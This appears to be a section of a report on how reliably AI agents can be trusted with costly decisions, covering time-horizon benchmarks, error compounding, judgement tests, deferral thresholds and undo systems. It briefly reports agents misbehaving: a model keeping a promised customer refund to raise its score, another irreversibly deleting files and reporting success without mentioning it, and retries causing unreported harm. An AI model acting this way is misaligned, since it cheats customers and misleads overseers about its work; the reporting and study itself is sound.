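The two horizons can be far apart. In a March note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and, on the same curve, an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. A user who needed the model to succeed on four tasks out of five, rather than one out of two, would therefore have had to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

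The 50 percent and 80 percent horizons both depend on the shape of the curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the whole curve. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results had improved.

METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, although that would be more useful for high-stakes work. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. Broken tasks would also matter more, because three among the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) would be enough to push a perfect agent below 99 percent. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50 and 80 percent horizons, whose trends are very similar.

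The METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest figures, from November 2026. Public models reached 50 percent horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did less well on tasks that called for judgement.

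The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if METR's human times were consistently off by as much as individual people differ from each other, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. The difficulty of a tenfold increase also depends on the starting length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

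Work inside companies is also messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's and Google's data on the work their own staff gave to AI with horizons projected from benchmark scores. At 80 percent success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The ratios are rough, because Naam derives the projections from a general index of capability instead of measuring the models on METR's tasks, and because critics suggest that some of the companies' tasks were impossible. Even so, a company that uses a published horizon to forecast how AI will perform on its own work is likely to expect too much.

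### How errors add up over a long task

Long tasks are harder partly because the success rates of their steps multiply. An agent with a 99 percent success rate per step completes a hundred steps without an error 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To have a 99 percent chance of completing all hundred, it would need a success rate of about 99.99 percent per step.

This calculation assumes that one uncorrected error ruins the task. If an agent gets 1 percent of steps wrong but notices and repairs 99 percent of those errors in time, only one step in 10,000 stays wrong, and the agent completes about 99 percent of 100-step tasks. Finding and fixing errors can therefore improve an agent's reliability as much as avoiding them.

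Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, extended this reasoning to METR's tasks. Ord's model has only one assumption: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The longest task that it completes with probability p is

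h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

where h is the 50 percent horizon. For a model with a 12-hour horizon like that of Opus 4.6, Ord's model and METR's curve give very different answers at high success rates.

| Required success rate | Longest task on METR's curve | Longest task with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
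| 99% | 19 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.4 seconds | 1 minute |

Below the 80 percent row, the values in both columns are extrapolated rather than measured. The 19 seconds and the 10 minutes are both extrapolated from the same 12 hours, and neither is reliable enough to justify delegating a large payment.

In 2025 Ord presented some good evidence that AI agents fail at a constant rate. A constant failure rate fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also predicted that the 80 percent horizon would be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured 0.25, which is within the margin of error. The fit was worse for people. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so at a constant failure rate they should have completed about 6 percent of 12-hour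 tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures mixed people of different ability.

Later work also found evidence against a constant failure rate for AI agents. Zhao recounts that Hamilton fitted curves that allow the failure rate to change during a task. In those fits, the rate appeared to fall as the task went on, for leading models and even more so for people. Ord then gave up the constant-rate hypothesis.

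Zhao shows that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. In the first hour, 27 percent of its attempts fail. By the ninth hour, nearly all the remaining attempts are at the easier tasks, and only 4.5 percent of them fail during that hour. The failure rate seems to have dropped by five-sixths, although it never changed on any task. Zhao proves that METR's type of curve can't rule out a constant failure rate if the curve falls gently enough, as it does for Opus 4.6, and can never rule out a rising one.

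Experiments that vary the length of one task are more informative. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) collected 10,664 runs of such tasks. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by a steady factor as the task grew longer, as a constant failure rate predicts. In the others it fell more suddenly, and strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length and then failed. For high-stakes work, a sudden drop is dangerous if nobody knows where it is, because tests on shorter tasks don't reveal it. A company that knows the critical length can keep every task well below it.

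Zhao also tested whether models do a step as accurately in a long task as in a short one. Two openly available models did a task in which a program could check each step. When Zhao doubled the number of steps, accuracy on the opening steps, which both versions shared, fell in all four experiments. The largest part of the drop seems to come from the longer lists the models had to read. A company that calculates an agent's reliability on a whole job from its error rate on single steps may therefore overestimate it.

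If the constant-rate model were roughly right, an agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability would have a horizon of about 23 minutes at 99 percent. At 99.99 percent, the break-even reliability for the unrecoverable 2-million-dollar payment, its horizon would be 14 seconds. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the 99 percent horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50 percent horizon did. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, would take about another year.

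### A million steps without an error

A team can also keep errors from accumulating by changing how the agent works. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent with 99.99 percent accuracy per move would have almost no chance of finishing without an error.

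MAKER prompted a small OpenAI model for one move at a time. Each request contained the strategy for the puzzle and the current position but not the long history of earlier moves. The system repeated each request and accepted a move once it had come up three more times than any other. It also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. It completed every move correctly.

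The voting is effective because its accuracy improves so fast. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, the answers are independent, and all the wrong ones agree with each other, which is the worst case. The chance that the right move is the first to lead by k votes is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each answer is 99 percent accurate and a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, the voting picks a wrong move about once in a million moves, which gives only a 34 percent chance of a perfect game. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to 99 percent and takes about four answers per move.

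Few jobs can be split up like this. Somebody must know the correct procedure in advance, a short description must contain everything the next step depends on, and each answer must be definite enough to compare with the others. Matching the figures on an invoice to those on an order meets these conditions fairly well, and so does checking that each switching operation on a power grid follows an approved plan. Choosing the plan does not, because the steps only become clear along the way. METR chooses long tasks that unfold in this way, and gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

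Voting also works only if the copies' errors are independent. If a fraudster sends an invoice with false bank details, ten copies of the same model may all read the details correctly and vote to pay the fraudster. More votes would only make the company more confident in the wrong payment. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when copies fail together because of a weakness they share.

### Whether reliability follows from capability

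Some people expect this problem to go away as models improve, since a model that never fails is also perfectly consistent and would be right to be fully confident every time. METR's results give this view some support. The 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at about the same rate, so better models are more reliable on tasks of any given length and can also attempt longer ones. The improvements in calibration and rule-following that Rabanser and colleagues found also support this view.

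Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, and that agents are far from it on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two models with equal accuracy can differ as much as agents A and B do. They also point to how far reliability lagged behind accuracy in their own tests.

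Part of that gap may come from the consistency formula, which gives its lowest score to a task that an agent completes half the time. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10 to 50 percent, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0, and at 90 percent the score is back at 0.64. A model could therefore make far fewer mistakes than its predecessor and still show no gain on this metric.

The results on discrimination, a model's ability to pick out its own mistakes, are harder to dismiss. On GAIA's open-ended tasks, the newest models were no better at this than older ones. A more capable model will make fewer wrong payments, but a company with millions at stake also needs to know which payments to send to a clerk.

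## Judgement where the right answer is unclear or slow to appear

A company can't quickly check whether it was right to buy a competitor, insure itself against a rise in fuel prices or shut down a plant because of an odd vibration, the way it can check an invoice against an order. These decisions often involve far more money than a supplier payment. It may take five years to see whether an acquisition has worked, and even then the board can't see how the company would have done without it. A manager who shuts down a plant may never learn whether it would have failed.

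Good decisions sometimes lose money. Suppose an airline pays 1 million dollars a year for a hedge, a contract that pays it 30 million dollars if fuel prices jump, which they do in one year out of twenty. The hedge gains the airline half a million dollars a year on average, but there is a 77 percent chance that it pays out nothing in the first five years. A finance director who judged the hedge by those five years would probably cancel it.

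Luck hides differences in skill too. Suppose that one executive's acquisitions succeed 60 percent of the time in the long run and another's succeed 50 percent of the time. After ten acquisitions each, the worse executive has a 25 percent chance of having the better record and a 16 percent chance of having an equal one. By the usual statistical standards, a board would need to see several hundred acquisitions from each to tell them apart. An AI agent could advise many companies at once and build a record faster, but the outcomes would still take years to appear, and by then its developer would have replaced the model.

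Developers face the same difficulty in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Newsroom America reports that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A developer can ask people to rate the answers instead, but the model may then learn to please the raters. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) note in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that a better model can have worse judgement if its developer trained it more aggressively to appease users.

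### Using experts as the answer key

When outcomes aren't available, a tester can ask experts to score the decisions. METR did this in November 2026 with two kinds of task related to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were still rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were rated "clearly below the bar", so a design could presumably pass the bar without being good enough for METR to use. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But on coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

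The philosophical arguments probably came from Cooper and colleagues' dataset, which METR (2026) had used in September to test Opus 5.5. It contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, voting systems and AI safety. It is based on the idea that experts who can't agree whether a moral theory is true can often agree whether an objection to it is good. They rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central the criticised point was and how well the criticism succeeded, and gave it an overall mark.

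One of the texts is an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only describes what somebody believes, and three experts gave the critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique, which the experts marked at 0.95 or above, is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

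Cooper and colleagues also measured how often models ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, with worse mistakes counting for more. Lower scores are better. Random marking scored 0.173, Claude 3 Opus 0.148 and GPT-5, the best model in the test, 0.080. More capable models were generally better judges, but letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. It improved Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.090 to 0.086 and worsened Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, both changes within the margin of error. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

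These were models from 2025, and current ones may well do better. If the guess is right, though, a company can't infer from an agent's progress on checkable work that its judgement has improved as much. METR (2026) saw a similar gap when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model completed some software tasks that no public model had managed before, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. An agent advising on an acquisition would have to decide how to measure success and which information to prioritise before it calculated anything. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

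A model scored by experts can lose points for noticing something the experts missed. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the ranking of models measures how closely they agree with Cooper's marks. Other experts rated some of the critiques and discussed large disagreements, which helps, but they could all have missed the same thing. A board that scored an agent's advice on acquisitions would likewise measure how closely the agent's judgement matched the board's. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

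### Research tasks at OpenAI

Work inside a company mixes checkable steps with judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks from its staff without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13 to 35 percent.

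Success also varied widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Engineers can test such code for speed and correct output, while somebody who watches a training run has to judge whether an odd curve matters. Since the agents did better at the work that depends more on judgement, they evidently fail for other reasons too, such as the complexity of the code. The monitoring figure may also be less certain than the coding one, because it can take some time to discover that an agent missed a warning sign.

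The figures support delegating some of this work with a person close by, since a failed task mostly wastes time and computing power, but they don't support delegating decisions where a failure loses millions. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI itself thinks "humans are still central to AI development". Progress on this messier work may also be slower than benchmarks suggest. Naam calculates that the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

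### Forecasting, where judgement can be scored

The results from forecasting are more favourable to AI. On the website Metaculus, people and AI systems forecast things such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the site scores them once the answer is known. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record means nothing if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise. Forecasting scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing forecasters who answered the same questions.

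Bots have caught up quickly by this standard. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th in the Metaculus Cup of summer 2025, and one using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in spring 2026. The spring result is less impressive than it looks, because most of the 1,130 entrants answered few of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd against the 54 who answered most of them. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI system had won the cup before.

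Professionals have also lost most of their lead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had been ahead by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) came to a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, on a different test.

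In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) disputes how much the ForecastBench result proves. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters receive the current market price with each of these questions. Of the forecasters with enough settled questions to test, 442 scored worse than that price, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. Superforecasters didn't beat it either. A bot could therefore do very well on these questions by copying the price, but a company considering a private acquisition has no such price to copy.

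A forecast is also only part of a decision. To decide on an acquisition, a board needs to know how profits would develop with the purchase and without it, but it will only ever see one outcome. Somebody also has to think of the right questions, which Metaculus does for its contestants. Even so, the contests are good evidence that AI systems have some judgement. Before a company trusts an agent's view of an acquisition, it can run a similar test. It can have the agent forecast a few hundred things whose outcomes the company will soon know, such as next month's sales or which suppliers will deliver late, and compare the agent's accuracy with that of its own managers.

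### Running a business for weeks or months

Other tests score a long series of decisions in money. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of the company Andon Labs gave models 500 dollars to run a simulated vending machine. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of 2 dollars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about 2,200 dollars over five runs, while a person who tried it once finished with 844. In its worst run, the model sold nothing and ended with 476 dollars. Failures often began with a small misunderstanding. A model would assume that an order had arrived, find that it couldn't stock the machine, and conclude that the business had failed when it only needed to wait for the delivery, and in one run a model tried to report the daily fee to the FBI.

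Newer models earned more in Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year from the same starting capital. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 5,500 dollars in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around 63,000. Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and keeping the refund raised its score, which is measured in dollars.

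In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop with real goods and customers in the company's San Francisco office. Over about a month, the value of the business fell from about 1,000 dollars to under 800. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, passed up an offer of 100 dollars for drinks that cost 15, and let customers talk it into discounts. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly made a profit. Staff could still mislead them, and one agent was ready to agree to buy onions at a fixed future price until somebody pointed out that US law forbids such contracts.

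Results from trading are even harder to interpret. In October and November 2025 the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with 10,000 dollars of real money. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained 22 percent, GPT-5 had lost about 63 percent, and four of the six had lost money. If each model had a 50 percent chance of making money, two or fewer of the six would do so about a third of the time. The contest therefore can't show whether the winner had skill or the losers lacked it.

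Developers have since replaced all these models, so the profits are a poor guide to what current ones would earn. The spread between runs matters more for delegation. Andon Labs could average five runs of a simulated machine, but a company that hands over its real treasury gets only one run, which may go as badly as the worst of those five.

### When a system should pass a decision to a person

An agent with uneven judgement can still be useful if it acts on the decisions it is sure of and passes the others on. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out where to draw the line for machines that read printed characters and could decline to guess. Let c be the probability that the system's decision is right, L the loss from an error, and d the cost of deferring, which means passing the decision to a person. Assume for now that the person never errs. Acting then loses (1 − c)L on average, while deferring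 costs d, so the system should act only if (1 − c)L is less than d, or

c > 1 − d / L

If a wrong payment loses 2 million dollars and deferring costs 200 dollars, Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold for making the payment at 1 − 200/2,000,000, or 99.99 percent. The break-even reliability is almost the same, but it applies to the agent's average over all payments, while Chow's rule applies to each payment separately. An agent that gets 1 percent of payments wrong overall could therefore still handle the easy ones, if it can tell which they are.

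| Decision | Loss from an error (dollars) | Cost of deferring (dollars) | Confidence needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Large payment, 99% recoverable | 20,000 | 200 | 99% |
| Large payment, not recoverable | 2,000,000 | 200 | 99.99% |
| Switching to relieve an overloaded power line | 5,000,000 | 500,000 | 90% |

In the last row, deferring carries a 10 percent chance of the same blackout that a wrong switching operation would cause. A system that has to act within seconds may therefore be right to act with less confidence than one paying an invoice, even though more is at stake.

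As with break-even reliability, the person's own mistakes lower the threshold. If a person gets a share e(H) of the deferred decisions wrong, at the same loss L, deferring costs d + e(H)L and the system should act if

c > 1 − d / L − e(H)

If the clerk gets one large payment in 1,000 wrong, the threshold falls from 99.99 to 99.89 percent. The relevant error rate is the clerk's rate on the cases the agent refers to the clerk, which is probably higher than usual because those cases are harder.

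For an acquisition, the person's error rate outweighs everything else in the formula. If executives get 40 percent of such decisions wrong, and deferring does little harm compared with a wrong decision, the agent should act whenever it is more than about 60 percent sure. This threshold is hard to apply, even though it looks low. Nobody knows the executives' error rate precisely, for the same reasons that acquisitions are hard to score, and nobody can easily check that the agent is right 60 percent of the time when it reports 60 percent confidence. A board that keeps the decision avoids relying on a comparison it can't make, though it isn't necessarily a better judge than the agent.

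### Why 99.99 percent confidence is hard to check

Payments have clear right answers, but a company would still struggle to confirm that an agent is right 99.99 percent of the time when it reports 99.99 percent confidence. The company would have to check tens of thousands of payments made at that confidence level, which would take centuries at 100 large payments a year. The checkers would also have to make fewer mistakes than the agent, or most of the apparent errors would be their own.

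Ordinary calibration scores are too coarse to help. Suppose an agent reports 99.99 percent confidence in each of a group of payments but gets only 99.9 percent of them right. On the squared-error measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, this overconfidence worsens the agent's average score by less than one millionth. But the company loses an average of 2,000 dollars when it acts on one of those payments, ten times the cost of passing it to a clerk.

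An agent's high confidence is also least trustworthy when somebody is trying to deceive it. The agent may be too sure that a well-forged invoice is real to refer it to a person for review, and tests on honest invoices would never reveal the problem, however many the company ran.

The agent's confidence is much easier to check when the company can recover most of a wrong payment. At the 99 percent threshold in the table, a few hundred checked payments can show whether that confidence is roughly right.

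## Detecting, containing and undoing errors

How much of a wrong payment a company recovers depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake and what they can still do about it.

### From the mistake to the repair

Suppose a faulty update at nine in the morning makes a refund agent approve every request. Each hour it pays 200 wrong refunds of 50 dollars, a loss of 10,000 dollars. At noon a clerk notices the unusual number of refunds, and at half past twelve an engineer switches the agent off. By then the company has lost 35,000 dollars. Over the next month it persuades customers to return 7,000 dollars of that.

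An automatic alarm that stopped the agent after half an hour would have limited the loss to $5,000. A cap of $2,000 in refunds per hour would have limited it to $8,000, even if nobody had checked before noon.

The share of a loss that a company recovers, r, is the product of two numbers:

r = d × s

Here d is the chance that somebody detects the error in time to act, and s is the average share of the loss that they can then recover. If the accounts department catches nine wrong payments in ten before the recipient has spent the money, and gets back 95 percent of that money, it recovers 85.5 percent overall. Even a perfect refund procedure would only raise this to 90 percent, because the department finds the tenth payment too late. To recover 99 percent, it would need both d and s to be about 99.5 percent.

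Engineers set two targets for recovering from a failure. The recovery time objective is the longest that a service may stay down. The recovery point objective is the largest amount of recent data that the organisation is willing to lose, measured in time. Suppose a company backs up its bookings at midnight, an agent deletes them at five in the afternoon, and staff restore the backup by nine. The service is down for four hours, and the company loses 17 hours of bookings. A company with a recovery point objective of one hour would need to back up its bookings every hour.

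Frequent backups don't help if nobody notices the error until after the last clean backup has been deleted. If an agent starts corrupting customer records and the company keeps each backup for 30 days, then after 30 days every remaining backup contains corrupted records.

Repair time also determines availability, the share of time that a service is working. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a 2026 design for running many agents together, lists the time between failures and the time to repair them as evidence of it. The usual formula is

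availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

A booking system that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair is available 99.0 percent of the time. Either cutting the repair to one hour or making failures ten times rarer would raise this to 99.9 percent. But availability measures only lost hours, so it would not count an agent's transfer of 2 million dollars to a fraudster if the service kept running.

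### When an error has to be caught in real time

An agent can do a lot of damage before a person looks at its work. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that follow an agent's actions as they happen and either stop the agent or alert a person when something looks wrong. The need for these monitors depends on three factors.

| Factor | Greater need | Smaller need |
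|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The agent can change critical systems or affect people's health | The agent schedules meetings or summarises documents |
| Reversibility | It moves money, deletes data or sends messages | It works in a test environment |
| Affordances, meaning what its software enables it to do | It chooses and combines its own tools and remembers earlier sessions | It follows a fixed procedure with set tools |

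An agent that can take more kinds of action needs closer monitoring because its failures are more likely to be subtle or to cause further failures. Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly tuned monitor may raise more false alarms than people can handle or miss the failures that matter. Partnership on AI therefore recommends layers of checks before an action, during it and across several steps.

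An agent's own report is a poor substitute for a monitor. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, describes a task whose instructions began with archiving one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all, including the archive it had just made, and reported success without mentioning that the deletion was irreversible. Someone who read only that report would have had no reason to look for a backup.

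### Ways to keep an action recoverable

A dry run shows what a command would do without carrying it out. The agent submits the command in test mode, the software lists the files it would delete or the payments it would make, and a person or program checks the list. A dry run reveals a wrong payment amount, but not that a supplier is a fraudster.

In staging, the agent makes all its changes to a separate copy, somebody compares the copy with the original, and the changes take effect together only if they pass. *Cordon* (2026) makes reversible changes in a shadow copy and holds messages and other outward-facing actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. Checking the whole task can expose a problem that no single step reveals, such as an agent reading a confidential file in one step and emailing a summary of it in another.

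A company can also add a delay before the commit point. For example, when the agent requests a deletion, the software can hide the data immediately and delete it two days later unless somebody cancels the request. The delay has to be longer than people usually take to notice a mistake.

A snapshot saves a system's state at a known moment so that a rollback can restore it after an action. But a rollback can erase legitimate work that people did after the snapshot. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files that somebody else had changed after an agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text exactly but wiped out the other person's changes. Merging the versions preserved those changes when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, but left overlapping edits for somebody to resolve.

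When a task involves several organisations, no single snapshot covers all of it. One method for such tasks is the saga, which database researchers proposed in 1987. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes it as splitting a long transaction into smaller ones, each with a compensating operation that can undo its effects. Suppose an agent reserves a budget, places an order and then tries to book a courier. If the booking fails, the software cancels the order and then releases the budget. It works backwards because later steps depend on earlier ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that compensation can also fail, as it would if the supplier refused to cancel the order.

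Finally, a company can keep backups that the agent can't delete. They should be under a different account, with credentials the agent can't find, because a backup doesn't protect data from an agent that can delete both.

These methods work best on data that the company controls. They do much less for payments, disclosures and physical damage.

| Method | Wrong payment | Disclosure of a secret | Damaged equipment |
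|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run or staging | Shows the amount and payee, but may not expose a fraudster | Shows the text and recipient before sending | Helps as far as the simulation is accurate |
| Delay | Works until the bank settles the payment | Works until the message goes out | Works if the operator can afford to wait |
| Snapshot or backup | Restores the company's books but not its money | Restores the file but not its secrecy | Restores the control settings but not a burnt-out transformer |
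| Compensation | Depends on the recipient's cooperation | A correction or apology reduces some of the harm | Repair or replacement may take months |

For all three, the company has to do most of its checking before the action. *Parallax* (2026), a design for separating an agent's reasoning from its power to act, recommends taking snapshots before destructive local actions and requiring human approval for irreversible actions outside the system.

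### Software that gives agents an undo

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed one of the first general undo systems for language models. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. Waiting for the result is safe only if a bad action can be undone or its harm is limited.

GoEX can ask the model for an action and a second action that reverses it. For databases and files, it tries the pair on a small copy to see whether the original state returns. Developers who want a firmer guarantee can supply the pairs themselves, hold a database transaction open until somebody confirms it, or keep earlier versions of files. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending email, GoEX restricts which accounts the agent can use. The paper presents a design and reports no test results. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that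 a reverse action written by a model may turn out to be wrong when it is first needed.

The next year, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested an undo system for agents that repair faults in cloud computing services. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it and a third tries a repair of up to 20 commands. The software records the state of the service first, and afterwards compares its severity with that of the original fault:

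severity = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of alerts, V the number of breached service agreements and L the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w set how much each matters. If severity is no higher than before the repair, the repair stays. Otherwise an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. In one example from the paper, severity rises from 12 to 18 while the agent moves work off a faulty machine, then falls to 9, so the repair stays. In another, a bad software version raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

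The STRATUS agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 9 of 13 repair problems on the AIOpsLab benchmark when it could undo a failed attempt before trying again. It solved 3 when it could retry without undoing, and 2 when it had only one attempt. Retrying therefore helped little unless the agent could first undo the failed attempt, although 13 problems are too few to measure precisely how much undoing helps.

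The guarantee that a failed repair leaves the service no worse holds only if the undo is exact and nobody else changes the service in the meantime. STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse and replaces some others, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The guarantee also covers only what the severity score measures, so a repair that cleared the alerts but corrupted customer records could pass.

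Tests can also overstate what an agent has repaired. On another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved half of 18 problems. In eight problems it restarted components one by one, which worked because the artificial faults disappeared on restart. Faulty hardware or a wrong setting would have remained. *SREGym* (2026), which tested STRATUS with newer models alongside other agents, found that agents fixed 68 to 89 percent of problems with a correct diagnosis. They still fixed 22 to 62 percent when their first diagnosis was wrong, so a company can't assume that an agent found the cause because an alarm stopped.

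*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended undo to tasks that change both an agent's own computer and a remote database. It takes snapshots of the computer's files and running programs. Before each database change it saves the old values, and afterwards it records which rows changed, so that it can later undo the changes in reverse order. It refuses any request that it can't undo. In tests on recorded tasks, it increased running time by only 1 to 3 percent.

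The prototype can undo remote changes only in databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. That assumption would soon fail in a shared booking system. The tests measured how quickly the software could roll back changes, but not whether anybody would notice an error in time.

*POLAR* (2026) works out the undo steps before an action goes ahead, so that people can inspect them then instead of discovering after a failure that they don't work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback. That count includes software that only corrects the agent's own stored memories, and the survey found that undoing payments, deletions and other outside effects was rarer still.

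### When the agent tries to repair its own mistake

An agent that notices a failure usually tries again, which can make matters worse. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of shopping, email and other apps. The agents wrote short programs that made several changes. When a program crashed halfway, the agent rewrote it and ran it again. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, the second attempt did harm. After adjusting for how they had chosen the cases, the researchers estimated the rate at about 25 percent.

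Two-thirds of the harmful attempts repeated an action that had already worked, such as placing an order. In others, the agent emptied a shopping cart that existed before the task or ordered the wrong product. Across the whole sample, agents left the effects of 49 of the 51 harmful attempts in place at the end of the run. Most runs came from older or small models, so current leading models may do better.

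A simple monitor that checked for repeated requests found 75 percent of the duplicates but only 41 percent of all the harm, because a wrong deletion or order can happen without a repeated request. To find the rest, a monitor has to compare the final state of the accounts with what the user asked for.

Duplicate requests are a particular danger with payments. Suppose the bank makes a payment but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent. If the agent resends the instruction, the company pays twice. The standard protection is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent repeats a request, so the receiving computer can detect the repeat and ignore it.

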